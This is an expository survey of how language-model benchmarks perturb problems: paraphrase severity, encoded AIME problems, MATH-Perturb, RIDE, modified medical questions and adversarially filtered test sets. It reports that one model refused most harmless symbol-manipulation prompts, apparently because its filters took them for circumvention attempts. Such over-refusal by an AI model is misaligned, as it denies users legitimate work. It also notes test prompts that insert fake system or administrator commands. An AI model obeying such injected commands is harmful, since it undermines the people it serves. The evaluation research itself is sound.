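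The requested severity is the level that the generating model was told to produce. A model asked for a heavy paraphrase may return a light one, so Golsefid sorts the tests by measured severity. For five of the families, this depends on how much of the text changed:

severity = 1 − 2M/T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. If both texts have 100 characters and 80 of them match, the severity is 1 − 160/200 = 0.2. Each family has its own ranges for converting this number into a level. A test requested at level 3 counts as level 2 if its measured severity falls in the level 2 range.

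Severity measures the size of an edit, which can differ greatly from the edit's effect on difficulty. Swapping two sentences of equal length gives a severity of 0.5 because the method matches characters in order, but the problem may be just as easy. Deleting the word "not" gives a severity close to zero but can reverse the meaning.

Golsefid summarises each curve by its collapse point, the lowest level k at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the unedited problems:

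collapse point = min{k : acc(L_k) < 0.80 × acc(L_0)}

The reasoning model o4-mini solved 98% of the unedited problems, so its threshold was 78.4%. The much smaller phi4-mini solved 72.3%, so its threshold was 57.8%. None of the four models collapsed on paraphrases or formatting at any level. Phi4-mini collapsed at level 2 of typing noise. GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 1 of irrelevant sentences and level 3 of extra background. All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, though o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only at level 5.

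Conflicting instructions do not fit well among the answer-preserving changes. At the highest levels, the added text includes commands presented as coming from the system or an administrator. The arithmetic is the same, but the model also has to choose which instruction to follow. A failure is therefore evidence of how the model handles competing commands, but only weak evidence about its robustness to rewording.

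The collapse point also depends on an arbitrary threshold, and chance can move it. A model that drops from 98% to 79% at every level never collapses by this definition. If the 573 paraphrases were spread evenly over the levels, each level would have about 115, and chance could move an accuracy of 75% by about 8 points in either direction. Publishing the whole curve for each family, with its uncertainty, is safer. The families should stay separate because a combined curve can mislead. For example, o4-mini's overall accuracy falls to 65% at level 5, but that level includes unanswerable questions with impossible premises.

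### Does encoding keep the difficulty constant?

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and tested eight models. Some transformations relabel words or insert double negations, and others reverse the text or interleave it with a second problem. Four write the text into a grid. In the "vertical snake", for example, the text runs down the first column, up the second, and so on. Except with double negations, the prompt explains the rule and tells the model to restore the problem before solving it. Golikov and colleagues used reversal programs to confirm that the originals can be recovered.

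Average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hardest-hit open models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, largely because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to get around its restrictions. Because of these refusals, Claude's average drop is poor evidence about its mathematical ability.

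The transformations make the task as a whole harder, although the mathematics is just as difficult once the model has restored the problem. The paper maintains that they keep the difficulty constant. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the horizontal snake encoding and 65% with the vertical one. The mathematics was identical, so the 34-point difference comes from the encoding.

Decoding a problem adds work, and errors can accumulate. At 99.9% accuracy per character, a model restores a 400-character problem perfectly only 67% of the time. A wrong digit usually changes the answer, though many other errors are harmless.

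Decoding also uses up tokens, and Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached their limit of about 32,000 tokens as wrong. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens and solved nothing, so many of its answers were probably cut off. The limit matters less for Qwen3-30B on the vertical snake, where the model averaged 13,000 tokens and solved about 1% of the problems.

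### Reporting the causes of failure separately

A tester can separate these causes by having the model write out the restored problem before solving it. A program then compares this text with the original. The table shows two invented models that each solve 90% of the base items and 42% of the encoded ones.

| Result per 100 attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 50 | 0 |
| Cut off by the token limit | 0 | 25 |
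| Finished, but restored the problem incorrectly | 4 | 25 |
| Restored the problem correctly, wrong answer | 4 | 8 |
| Restored the problem correctly, right answer | 42 | 42 |

Both models drop 48 points, but for different reasons. Model A's drop comes from refusals. It solves 42 of the 46 problems it restores, or 91%, so there is no sign that the encoding hurts its mathematics. Model B solves 42 of the 50 it restores, or 84%, and loses most of its points to cut-off answers and decoding errors. The gap between that 84% and its 90% on the base problems might mean that decoding interferes with the later reasoning. A better test would compare the 84% with Model B's accuracy on the base versions of the same 50 problems, since the problems it restored may be easier or harder than average.

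The overall score should still count refusals and cut-off answers as failures, because the user gets no solution in either case. Rerunning a sample of the cut-off attempts with a higher limit shows how many the model could have finished. Refusals should also be counted separately for each transformation, because an average over all 13 can hide the fact that a model refuses almost every prompt from one transformation and answers the others normally.

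## Rewriting a problem so that the old method fails

A model may apply the method it has learned for a type of problem without checking that the method still fits. Test builders look for this habit with solution-changing rewrites, in which a small edit makes the usual method fail. Paraphrasing and renaming cannot expose it because the learned method still works after those changes.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, give an example about the range of a function, meaning the set of values it can take. The original function is y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 1). The numerator factors into (x + 1)(x + 2), so y equals x + 2 except at x = −1, where the function has no value. The range is therefore every number except 1. If the denominator becomes x + 2, the same method works and the missing value is −1. If it becomes x, nothing cancels. The function is then y = x + 3 + 2/x, which takes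 no value between 3 − 2√2 and 3 + 2√2 (about 0.17 and 5.83). GPT-4o simplified this last function correctly, noted that x cannot be 0, and answered that the range is every number except 0. (The overview figure in the paper's first version makes a similar mistake. For the first two functions it excludes −1 and −2, which are the values that x cannot take, and marks GPT-4o's matching answers as correct.)

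### How MATH-Perturb was built

Huang and colleagues started from 279 problems at level 5, the hardest level of MATH, with 164 from its training set and 115 from its test set. For each problem, annotators wrote a simple variant that the original method still solves and a hard variant that needs a different method. They kept each edit as small as possible but had to change the answer, so that a model could not score by reciting the original one.

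The simple variants act as a control because they change the text and the answer but not the method. If a model loses accuracy only on the hard variants, new numbers alone do not explain the loss. In the hard variants, annotators might raise the degree of a polynomial, make a number too large for checking every case, or remove a convenient property such as symmetry.

The 12 annotators were PhD students with strong backgrounds in mathematics, and a second annotator checked each answer. The researchers also reviewed every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the recorded answer. This review would miss any wrong answer that o1-mini also gave, so any remaining errors would slightly favour o1-mini. The researchers did not allow models to run code because a brute-force program can easily solve many of the problems. The scores may understate what a model can do with ordinary access to tools.

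### Results for 18 models

All 18 models scored lower on the hard variants than on the originals. The table shows five of them.

| Accuracy (%) | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

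The abstract reports that o1-mini's score drops 16.49 points from the simple variants to the hard ones. Its drop from the original problems is 15.78 points. The choice of baseline matters more for GPT-4o, which drops 22.6 points from the simple variants and 27.6 from the originals. With 279 problems, chance can move a score near 80% by about 5 points in either direction, so it cannot explain drops of this size. GPT-4o lost more points than o1-mini, but o1-mini fell further in log-odds, a scale that allows for different starting scores.

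The simple variants did expose memorisation in one weak model. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the originals from the training portion but only 7% of their simple variants. On the test portion, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple variants. For o1-mini, the drop from originals to hard variants was about the same in both portions (15 and 17 points), so there is no sign that the drop came from recalling particular training problems. The comparison is not conclusive, because the test portion has also been public since 2021.

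Later papers sometimes describe these results too loosely. *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to resist misleading hints, attributes losses of 27–31% to "seemingly minor contextual changes". Those figures match the two largest of the 18 drops, for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. However, a hard variant changes the problem itself, not just its context.

The 2026 scores on Wizwand's leaderboard page *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-hard* come from small open models, the best of which reached 56.3%, so they provide little information about leading models. The 18 models in the original test date from 2024 or earlier. Their drops in score are useful for judging the test's design but are a poor estimate of how current models perform.

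### The round-table problem

In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the hard variant, the three people give presentations in a specific order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The three can be seated in 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways. The second presenter must sit between the other two, so there are 10 possible seats for that person and two ways to arrange the neighbours. The probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

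Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly reasoned that all three people must sit together, but then gave the original problem's answer, 1/12. It left out the condition that the second presenter sits in the middle, which only a third of the possible orders meet. Huang and colleagues ran the problem 20 times. The model answered correctly 10 times, and they attributed three of the 10 mistakes to this confusion with the original.

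Even those three mistakes are not clear evidence of memorization. Someone who had never seen the original could notice that the three people must sit together and forget that their order also matters. A second example is more convincing. The original asks for all integers n that satisfy an equation, while the variant changes the equation and asks only for the smallest. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly found the two solutions, 10 and 13, but gave both instead of just 10. Difficulty cannot explain this mistake, because the model solved the equation. But it might have overlooked the word "smallest" even if it had never seen the original.

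### How much of the drop is misapplied memory

Huang and colleagues designed the hard variants to require more advanced skills, and they say these variants are more difficult. A model that always checked whether its method applied could still lose accuracy through algebra mistakes, missed cases or gaps in its knowledge, so the total drop cannot measure how often models misapply a remembered method.

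The researchers got more direct evidence by reading wrong answers, concentrating on problems where a model failed the hard variant but solved the original or the simple variant. They inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that memorisation caused about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Even if they inspected 20 errors per model, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 22–61% and 11–47%, so the difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

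There were 56 problems of this kind for o1-mini. If 40% of those failures came from misapplied memory, and the model would otherwise have solved them, memory would account for about 8 of its 16 lost points. The sampling range alone puts this between 4 and 12 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the reader has to infer the cause of each failure from the model's written working, and Huang and colleagues note that memory mistakes often occur together with others.

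A program can instead count the wrong answers that would have been right for the original problem. On the hard variants, these made up 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors and 14 of GPT-4o's 169. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) made a similar count for textbook optimisation problems with an inverted task. About 10% of GPT-4o's wrong answers would have been the best solution to the textbook version. The share was 16% when the model wrote a program for a solver. Such counts are repeatable, but they miss many cases where a model uses the old method without reaching the old answer, as GPT-4o did on the range problem.

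Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution before the variant. GPT-4o improved from 62% to 77% on the simple variants, but only from 39% to 43% on the hard ones. On the hard variants, 24 of o1-mini's answers changed from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. The researchers describe the new errors as a misleading effect, and they conclude in the abstract that showing originals amplifies the memorisation problem.

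The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Models often change their answers between runs anyway, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on the round-table problem. To show that the example misled o1-mini, the researchers would need to compare the 24 losses with the number of losses between two runs without an example. They did test a randomly chosen example on the same topic, which helped less than the original. On the hard variants, GPT-4o scored 37% with the random example and 43% with the original.

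### A control of equal difficulty

The missing control is a set of new problems that are as hard as the variants but do not resemble a familiar original. With such a set, a tester can split the drop into two parts:

base accuracy − variant accuracy = (base accuracy − control accuracy) + (control accuracy − variant accuracy)

Suppose a model scores 94% on the originals, 78% on the hard variants and 84% on the controls. Greater difficulty then accounts for 10 points, and the misleading resemblance to the originals accounts for 6. A control score of 78% would give no sign that the resemblance had hurt the model. A control score below 78% would suggest that knowing the original had helped.

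Testers should match the controls to the variants in difficulty by giving both sets to people who have not seen the originals and matching the sets on success rate and solving time. They should not use the tested model's own failure rate for this, because that makes the second difference zero by construction. Models trained on data without the originals could provide another check. The two sets should also cover the same topics and need solutions of similar length.

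Other experiments show why this matching matters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning and measured how often the errors carried through. For one kind of error, the rate rose 16-fold as tasks became harder, while rates for the seven kinds tested differed comparatively little within a task. A small mismatch in difficulty could therefore hide the effect of a misleading original or be mistaken for it.

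People also do worse when a familiar method stops being useful. In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026), participants who had solved one puzzle solved 83.7% of later puzzles of the same type. When the types differed, participants solved only 44.0%. Differences in difficulty may explain some of this gap, since success rates ranged from 19% to 81% between types. Even so, a drop in performance after a change of method is not by itself peculiar to language models.

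Using easier base problems reduces the concern that the rewritten versions are harder, but does not remove it. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made subtle changes to elementary-school problems. Models scored higher when shown the original problem or other changed problems, but a gap of more than 30% remained. Advanced mathematics is unlikely to explain that gap, but the changed questions may be trickier for anyone, and ruling that out would require a control.

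*OMEGA* (2025) teaches the model a method during training, then tests it on problems of the same general type where that method fails or becomes impractically long. The training problems are hard enough that the model has to learn the method properly. The most informative comparison would be between the model's scores on the same test problems before and after this training, because the difficulty of the problems could not explain a drop.

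### Rewriting guided by estimated difficulty

Human annotators are expensive, so Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, trained a model to do the rewriting. The method has four steps:

1. Thirty-five language models answer 2,000 mathematics problems, and item response theory turns the results into a difficulty estimate for each problem.
2. A second program, the ranker, learns to predict from the text which of two problems is harder.
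3. An 8-billion-parameter model practises rewriting problems. It earns a reward when the ranker considers the new version harder and another when GPT-5-mini judges the new question and answer to be correct.
4. The trained model rewrites competition problems. GPT-5 filters out faulty ones, and human annotators check the remaining answers.

The ranker is only moderately accurate, with an AUC of about 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Filtering is essential because GPT-5 judged only 42.5% of the rewriting model's unfiltered output to be correct. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so wrongly rejecting valid problems that it could not solve would have raised its own score.

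Li, Xu and colleagues rewrote 30 problems from the 2024 AIME and 40 from the 2023 AMC, an easier competition. Each cell below gives the number of problems solved before and after rewriting.

| Model | AIME, out of 30 | AMC, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 30 → 29 | 40 → 38 |
| GPT-5 | 28 → 26 | 40 → 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 → 27 | 40 → 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Thinking | 28 → 25 | 40 → 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 16 → 11 | 35 → 33 |
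| Llama 4 Scout | 9 → 1 | 23 → 18 |

The first four models lost at most three problems out of 70, which is too few to show a weakness in any one of them. The average drop of 21.73% across 26 models reported in the abstract is relative, so Llama 4 Scout's fall from nine AIME problems to one counts as 89% rather than 27 percentage points. The results table lists 23 models, whose average relative drop is about 24%, or 9 percentage points.

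A drop on these rewrites is weaker evidence of misapplied memory than a drop on MATH-Perturb's hard variants. The rewriting model was prompted to make each problem significantly more difficult, for instance with more calculations or higher-level concepts, but the old method did not have to fail. Many rewrites also change the wording or add distracting information, so the overall drop reflects both greater difficulty and sensitivity to form.

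Li, Xu and colleagues tried to separate poor robustness from added difficulty by examining rewrites that changed only the wording, the numbers or irrelevant details. Models went from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹), and the researchers concluded that poor robustness, not difficulty, caused the drop. The significance test shows that the losses were not due to chance, but it cannot identify their cause. Their conclusion assumes that these rewrites are no harder than the originals, but new numbers can easily make a calculation harder.

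They also found drops of 11, 13 and 19 points on problems that were originally easy, medium and hard. They argue that if difficulty were the cause, the drops should differ significantly across the three groups. But a rewriting model that made every problem somewhat harder could produce similar drops at all three levels.

The ranker can also rate a question as harder when it is only more technical. One of the paper's examples asks how many times someone must draw 10 marbles from a bag of 100, returning them each time, to have a 95% chance of seeing every marble. The rewrite raises the probability to 99% and specifies which approximation and which bound to use. The answer then takes one line: 10 × ln(10,000) is about 92.1, so 93 draws are enough. The original gives no method, and its recorded answer of 76 appears to rest on the same approximation, though the question doesn't include it. An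 exact calculation gives 72. The rewrite may well be easier to answer correctly than the original.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) records more information about each rewrite. Its prompt asks a model whether a shortcut comes from incidental wording or is part of the core task. The model also labels a failure as fragile if a small wording change could restore the correct answer. Test builders could use these labels to choose rewrites for human review, though the labels are a model's judgments.

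### "None of the other answers" in medical questions

A similar test outside mathematics changes the answer options but not the question. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Choosing the most familiar-looking option no longer works on these questions, because the solver has to reject every specific answer.

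| Correct out of 68 | Original | Modified | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

(The paper's running text assigns three of these drops to the wrong models, but its table is consistent.) DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same score on the original questions but differed by 17 questions on the modified ones, so the test measures something that ordinary accuracy does not. Newer models may do better. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* notes that the experiment did not include GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both score above 96% on ordinary questions from Japan's medical licensing exam, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in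 large language models*, but those scores do not predict their performance on the modified questions.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model should keep its accuracy if it truly reasons, because the modified question requires the same clinical reasoning. But the modified question may well be harder for people too, and the study had no human participants. A student who half-remembers a treatment may recognise it in a list, but if it has been removed, the student has to be confident that every remaining treatment is wrong.

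Suppose a student knows 60% of the answers outright and can recognise the correct option in 70% of the other questions. The student scores 88% on the original questions, but only 60% on the modified ones if they pick a specific treatment whenever they are unsure. Ordinary partial knowledge can therefore produce a 28-point drop, which is close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

Some questions may also still be ambiguous. Medical exams often ask for the best next step, and removing the best option can leave another that a doctor would defend. The clinician who checked the 100 modified questions excluded 32 of them. If a second clinician rejected three more, those three could account for half of DeepSeek-R1's six-question drop, but only a small part of GPT-4o's.

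Three additions would make the result easier to interpret. Doctors or medical students could take the test, each seeing only one version of any question, to measure how much harder the change makes the questions. Testers could also replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers" and keep the correct one, to see whether the phrase itself affects the model. Finally, the model could answer the original questions without options. If it names the right treatment there but still picks a wrong one from the modified list, it has the medical knowledge but fails to reject the wrong options.

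## Test sets built from a model's mistakes

Adversarial selection, which builds a test from a target model's mistakes, has two main forms. In one, people write new questions until the model fails. In the other, a program removes items that are easy for models from an existing dataset.

### Questions written to defeat a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had people write questions for natural language inference, where a sentence can follow from a passage, contradict it or do neither. They collected the questions in three rounds:

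1. A paid writer sees a short passage and a label, such as "contradiction".
2. The writer composes a sentence that fits the label but that the model might misjudge.
3. The writer immediately sees the model's answer and the probability it gave each label. If the answer is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.
4. If the answer is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third settles any disagreement. The researchers discard sentences whose label remains in dispute.
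5. The researchers train a stronger model on the new data and begin the next round against it.

The test sets contain only sentences that the target model got wrong, and other people confirmed each error. The first target was BERT, a language model from 2018. Later rounds used several copies of its stronger successor, RoBERTa, with one copy picked at random for each turn.

The human check removed many apparent errors. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of the sentences, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 18.3%. In the third round, the model disagreed on 17.5% and the checkers confirmed an error on 8.6%, about half as many.

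*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a web platform and added question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Its main measure was the validated model error rate, the number of confirmed errors divided by the number of examples people wrote. The rate ranged from 33% for natural language inference to 44% for hate speech. It is more informative than accuracy on the confirmed errors because it also counts the examples the model got right. But Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to find far more errors than crowd workers, so two models' rates are comparable only if similar writers worked under similar conditions.

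### Filtering out the easy items

A dataset can contain accidental patterns that give away the answer, such as negation words that mark contradictions. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) describes AFLite, an algorithm that removes items models can answer from such patterns, without anyone having to identify the patterns first.

The program first trains a model on a small part of the data and uses it to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers. It then splits these items at random many times. For each split, it trains a simple classifier on one part and uses it to predict the labels of the other. An item's predictability score is the share of these predictions that are correct. The program removes the items with the highest scores above a set threshold and repeats the process on the rest. It stops when too few items exceed the threshold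 or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, using three models to produce the lists of numbers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model used for filtering | RoBERTa | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 92.6 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| ESIM with GloVe (older and weaker) | 78.9 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 71.4 | 61.8 | 80.3 |
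| RoBERTa | 62.6 | 57.0 | 77.8 |

The tested models also trained on filtered data, so they had fewer training examples. RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset the same size as the smallest filtered set, so having fewer examples explains only about 4 of the 30 points it lost.

People also scored 10 points lower after filtering. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy questions as well as ones that contain accidental clues. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa also depended on which model was used for filtering. BERT scored 1.3 points below RoBERTa on the full data, 9.6 points below after filtering with BERT, and 5.6 points below after filtering with RoBERTa.

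### Screening in current benchmarks

The models in these experiments are now obsolete, but benchmark builders still screen questions against leading models. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, OpenAI's set of expert-written science problems. Writers had to change any draft olympiad problem that an internal OpenAI model solved, and they discarded or substantially changed any draft research task on which a model scored highly.

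Wang and colleagues expect the screening to bias the benchmark against the models used for it. On the olympiad problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 76%. GPT-5.2 might have had a larger lead without the screening, but how much larger depends on how closely it resembles the internal models, which Wang and colleagues do not name.

### How equal models get different scores

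Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly, and a builder keeps the 200 that A gets wrong. A scores 0% on this test if it gives the same answers again. B's score depends on how many of its own mistakes fall among those 200:

B's score = 1 − (items that both get wrong / items that A gets wrong)

If B's mistakes are independent of A's, B gets 40 of the 200 items (20%) wrong and scores 80%. If B shares half of A's failures, it gets 100 wrong and scores 50%. The table adds a weaker model, C, whose mistakes are independent of A's.

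| Model | Correct out of 1,000 | Wrong on the selected 200 | Score on the selected 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 0% |
| B, mistakes independent of A's | 800 | 40 | 80% |
| B, sharing half of A's failures | 800 | 100 | 50% |
| C, mistakes independent of A's | 700 | 60 | 70% |

If B resembled A, C would therefore rank above both, even though A and B are better models. B is most likely to share A's failures if the two have similar training data or were derived from the same earlier model.

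In *Adversarial NLI*, the ranking of two models changed with the test set's target. Nie and colleagues trained a BERT model and a RoBERTa model on the same two ordinary datasets. On SNLI, BERT scored 91.3% and RoBERTa 92.6%. On the first adversarial test set, which targeted this BERT model, BERT scored 0% and RoBERTa 47.6%. The second and third sets targeted RoBERTa models. BERT scored 28.9% and RoBERTa 25.4% on the second, and 28.8% and 22.1% on the third. Guessing would score 33%. The RoBERTa model in this comparison was not one of the targets, which had received extra training, but it seems to have shared many of their weaknesses.

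### Bowman's objections

Bowman, in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, a set of slides for a talk, argues that test sets made entirely of one system's failures cannot measure either relative or absolute performance. (Relative performance here means which of several models is better, and absolute performance means how well a model can do the task.)

His argument about relative performance is the one in the example above, that the target model scores zero by design and models similar to it score low. He calls such patterns ranking artifacts because a reader can predict them without knowing how good the models are.

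On absolute performance, Bowman argues that any system that makes even occasional mistakes, or debatable judgments, will score 0% on a test made only of those cases. A person who understands a language perfectly well would also score 0% on a test built from their own mistakes, so a low score on such a test cannot show that a system lacks the ability. Bowman worries that researchers who overlook this will make unjustified negative claims about language models, and that people who deploy the models will stop trusting those researchers' other warnings.

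Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that making a test harder does not make it more representative of the task. In their view, adversarial test sets guarantee poor results for current models while obscuring the abilities a benchmark should measure. A weak benchmark may leave out some skill or contain wrong answers, and collecting a model's failures does not directly fix either problem.

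A builder who filters a known collection can answer the objection to absolute scores by reporting how many items were removed. If Model A scores 0% on the 200 selected items but solved the 800 removed ones, its original score was 80%. This calculation is impossible for questions that people wrote to defeat a model, because those questions were not selected from a larger collection. The objection to relative scores is weaker when both models being compared are unrelated to the target, but a tester needs some evidence that they share its failures to the same extent.

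Bowman still considers adversarial collection promising for training and for analysing a model's behaviour. The results from *Adversarial NLI* support its use in training. BERT's accuracy on the first test set rose from 0% to 57.2% after training on data from all three rounds, while its SNLI accuracy barely changed, from 91.3% to 90.9%. For analysis, a researcher who notices that many collected failures involve negation could build an ordinary test of negation from a representative sample of sentences.

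He also thinks it is useful to compare the robustness of a known set of models. For a fair comparison, a tester could give the same writers the same number of attempts against each model and compare the confirmed error rates. The writers would then target every model, whereas a test set built from A's failures targets only A.

For benchmarks, Bowman recommends deciding which skills and subjects matter, hiring careful writers to write items that sample them, and checking every item thoroughly. This is slower, but he argues that it can still be practical because benchmarks no longer need large training sets. He also considers small test sets safer to use now that hyperparameter tuning (adjusting the settings used in training) matters much less.

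### Rankings under 18 filters

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of target model matters. They applied AFLite to four datasets, two for natural language inference and two for commonsense questions, basing the filter on each of 18 models in turn. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set. They filtered only the test data, so the tested models were trained on the full training sets.

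Filters built from stronger models generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test set of MNLI, one of the inference datasets. On the version filtered with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about 33%.

The model rankings varied with the filter. Almost every model fell several places on the test filtered with its own base model, and none rose. The order still varied when these cases were excluded. On the commonsense questions, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, although their exact order changed. On the inference datasets, the strongest filters distorted the order much more.

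Some of that instability is noise, as Phang and colleagues point out. Strong filters left scores on the inference datasets between about 35% and 45%, where a few answers can change a model's rank. If 2,000 items remained after filtering, chance could move a score of 40% by about 2 points in either direction, enough to reorder many of the 18 models within a 10-point range. But noise would not make models fall so consistently on tests filtered with their own base models, so those drops are better evidence of unfairness than the changes in rank.

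Phang and colleagues also examined two collections that people had written against particular models, *Adversarial NLI* and the question-answering set AdversarialQA. Both were harder for all the models and seemed especially hard for the models they targeted. Only two of the 18 models had served as targets, so this evidence is more limited than the evidence about AFLite, which came from 18 filters.

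A workshop abstract by Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022), published under the same title, adds a third way to build test sets, the TextFooler attack, which alters existing examples. It reports that all three methods can make tests harder and rankings can be unstable and highly sensitive to the choice of target model.

### Several targets and future models

Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that examples could depend too heavily on one target model and suggested using several models with different designs. This shares the disadvantage among the target models but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, suppose A and B make independent mistakes and the builder keeps every item that either model gets wrong. The test then has 360 items, and A and B each score 44%. A third model that also solves 80% of the original items, with mistakes independent of theirs, scores 80%.

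They conceded that no choice of current targets can account for future models. They hoped that a varied group of good models would be a reasonable substitute, but said there was no guarantee. A recent experiment gives reason to doubt that it would be. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered legal multiple-choice questions, aiming to keep only those that a model could not answer from the options alone. The filtering continued until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% with the question text hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, also without the question text. The filter had removed clues that Haiku could use but left many that a stronger model could use.

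### Why faulty items accumulate

Adversarial selection, like difficulty levels based on failures, tends to collect items with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have wrong keys and the target model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly. If it is marked wrong on all 30 faulty items, it fails 127 items, and 24% of the selected test is faulty. If the model answers 98% of the sound items correctly, it fails only 49 items and 61% of them are faulty, so careful checking matters more when the target model is better.

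*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found a similarly high share of benchmark errors in practice. Experts audited cases from six physics benchmarks in which leading models had been marked wrong, and 63% of these cases were due to errors in the benchmarks. Anyone who built a test from such failures without checking them would end up with mostly bad questions.

Ambiguous questions accumulate for the same reason. In Phang and colleagues' study, five people had labelled each item in the inference datasets, and they agreed less often on the items left by filters based on stronger models. Those items might be mislabelled, ambiguous or easy to misjudge, and the researchers could not tell which. Using several target models would not solve this problem, because the same pattern appeared across filters.

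### Recovering performance on the original items

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, propose a way to estimate how a model would have done on the original mix of items. The tester measures accuracy separately at each level of difficulty and then weights the levels by how common they were in the original data:

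original accuracy = Σ (original share of level h × accuracy at level h)

Suppose the original data were 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, and the adversarial test is 20% easy, 30% medium and 50% hard. A model that solves 95% of easy items, 80% of medium items and 40% of hard items scores 63% on the adversarial test. Weighting its results by the original proportions gives an estimated accuracy of 85%.

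The method requires the items at each difficulty level to be a representative sample of the original items at that level. In the paper's notation, the probability of an item given its difficulty, p(μ|h), must be the same in both sets. A builder may include more hard items, but may not choose among equally hard items based on which ones a particular model fails.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets, measuring difficulty by the average error of many earlier models. They built one test by combining a random sample with the hardest of the remaining images. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, an image classifier scored 69.1% on this test. With the correction, its estimated score on the original data was 76.4%, close to the measured 76.7%.

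Choosing equal numbers of hard images from every category made the estimates less accurate, because it changed which images represented each difficulty level. On a set of clothing pictures, a simple network's estimated accuracy was 78.8%, while its measured accuracy was 75.0%.

The condition rules out the most direct form of adversarial selection, which keeps only the items that A fails. A then scores 0% at every difficulty level, so its weighted score is also 0% whatever the weights. The estimate will also be too low for a model that shares A's failures. For questions that people wrote to defeat a model, there may be no original distribution to recover. The correction is therefore most useful when the builder draws a larger share of hard items from a known dataset and measures their difficulty with a broad group of other models.

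### Requiring people to succeed

If people reliably answer a question that models get wrong, it is less likely to be faulty or simply hard for everyone. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, use this idea in AdvScore, a measure of whether a dataset is still adversarial. They fit item response theory to the answers of people and models together and calculate a score for each question:

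AdvScore = margin × (1 + discrimination bonus) / (1 + expert disagreement)

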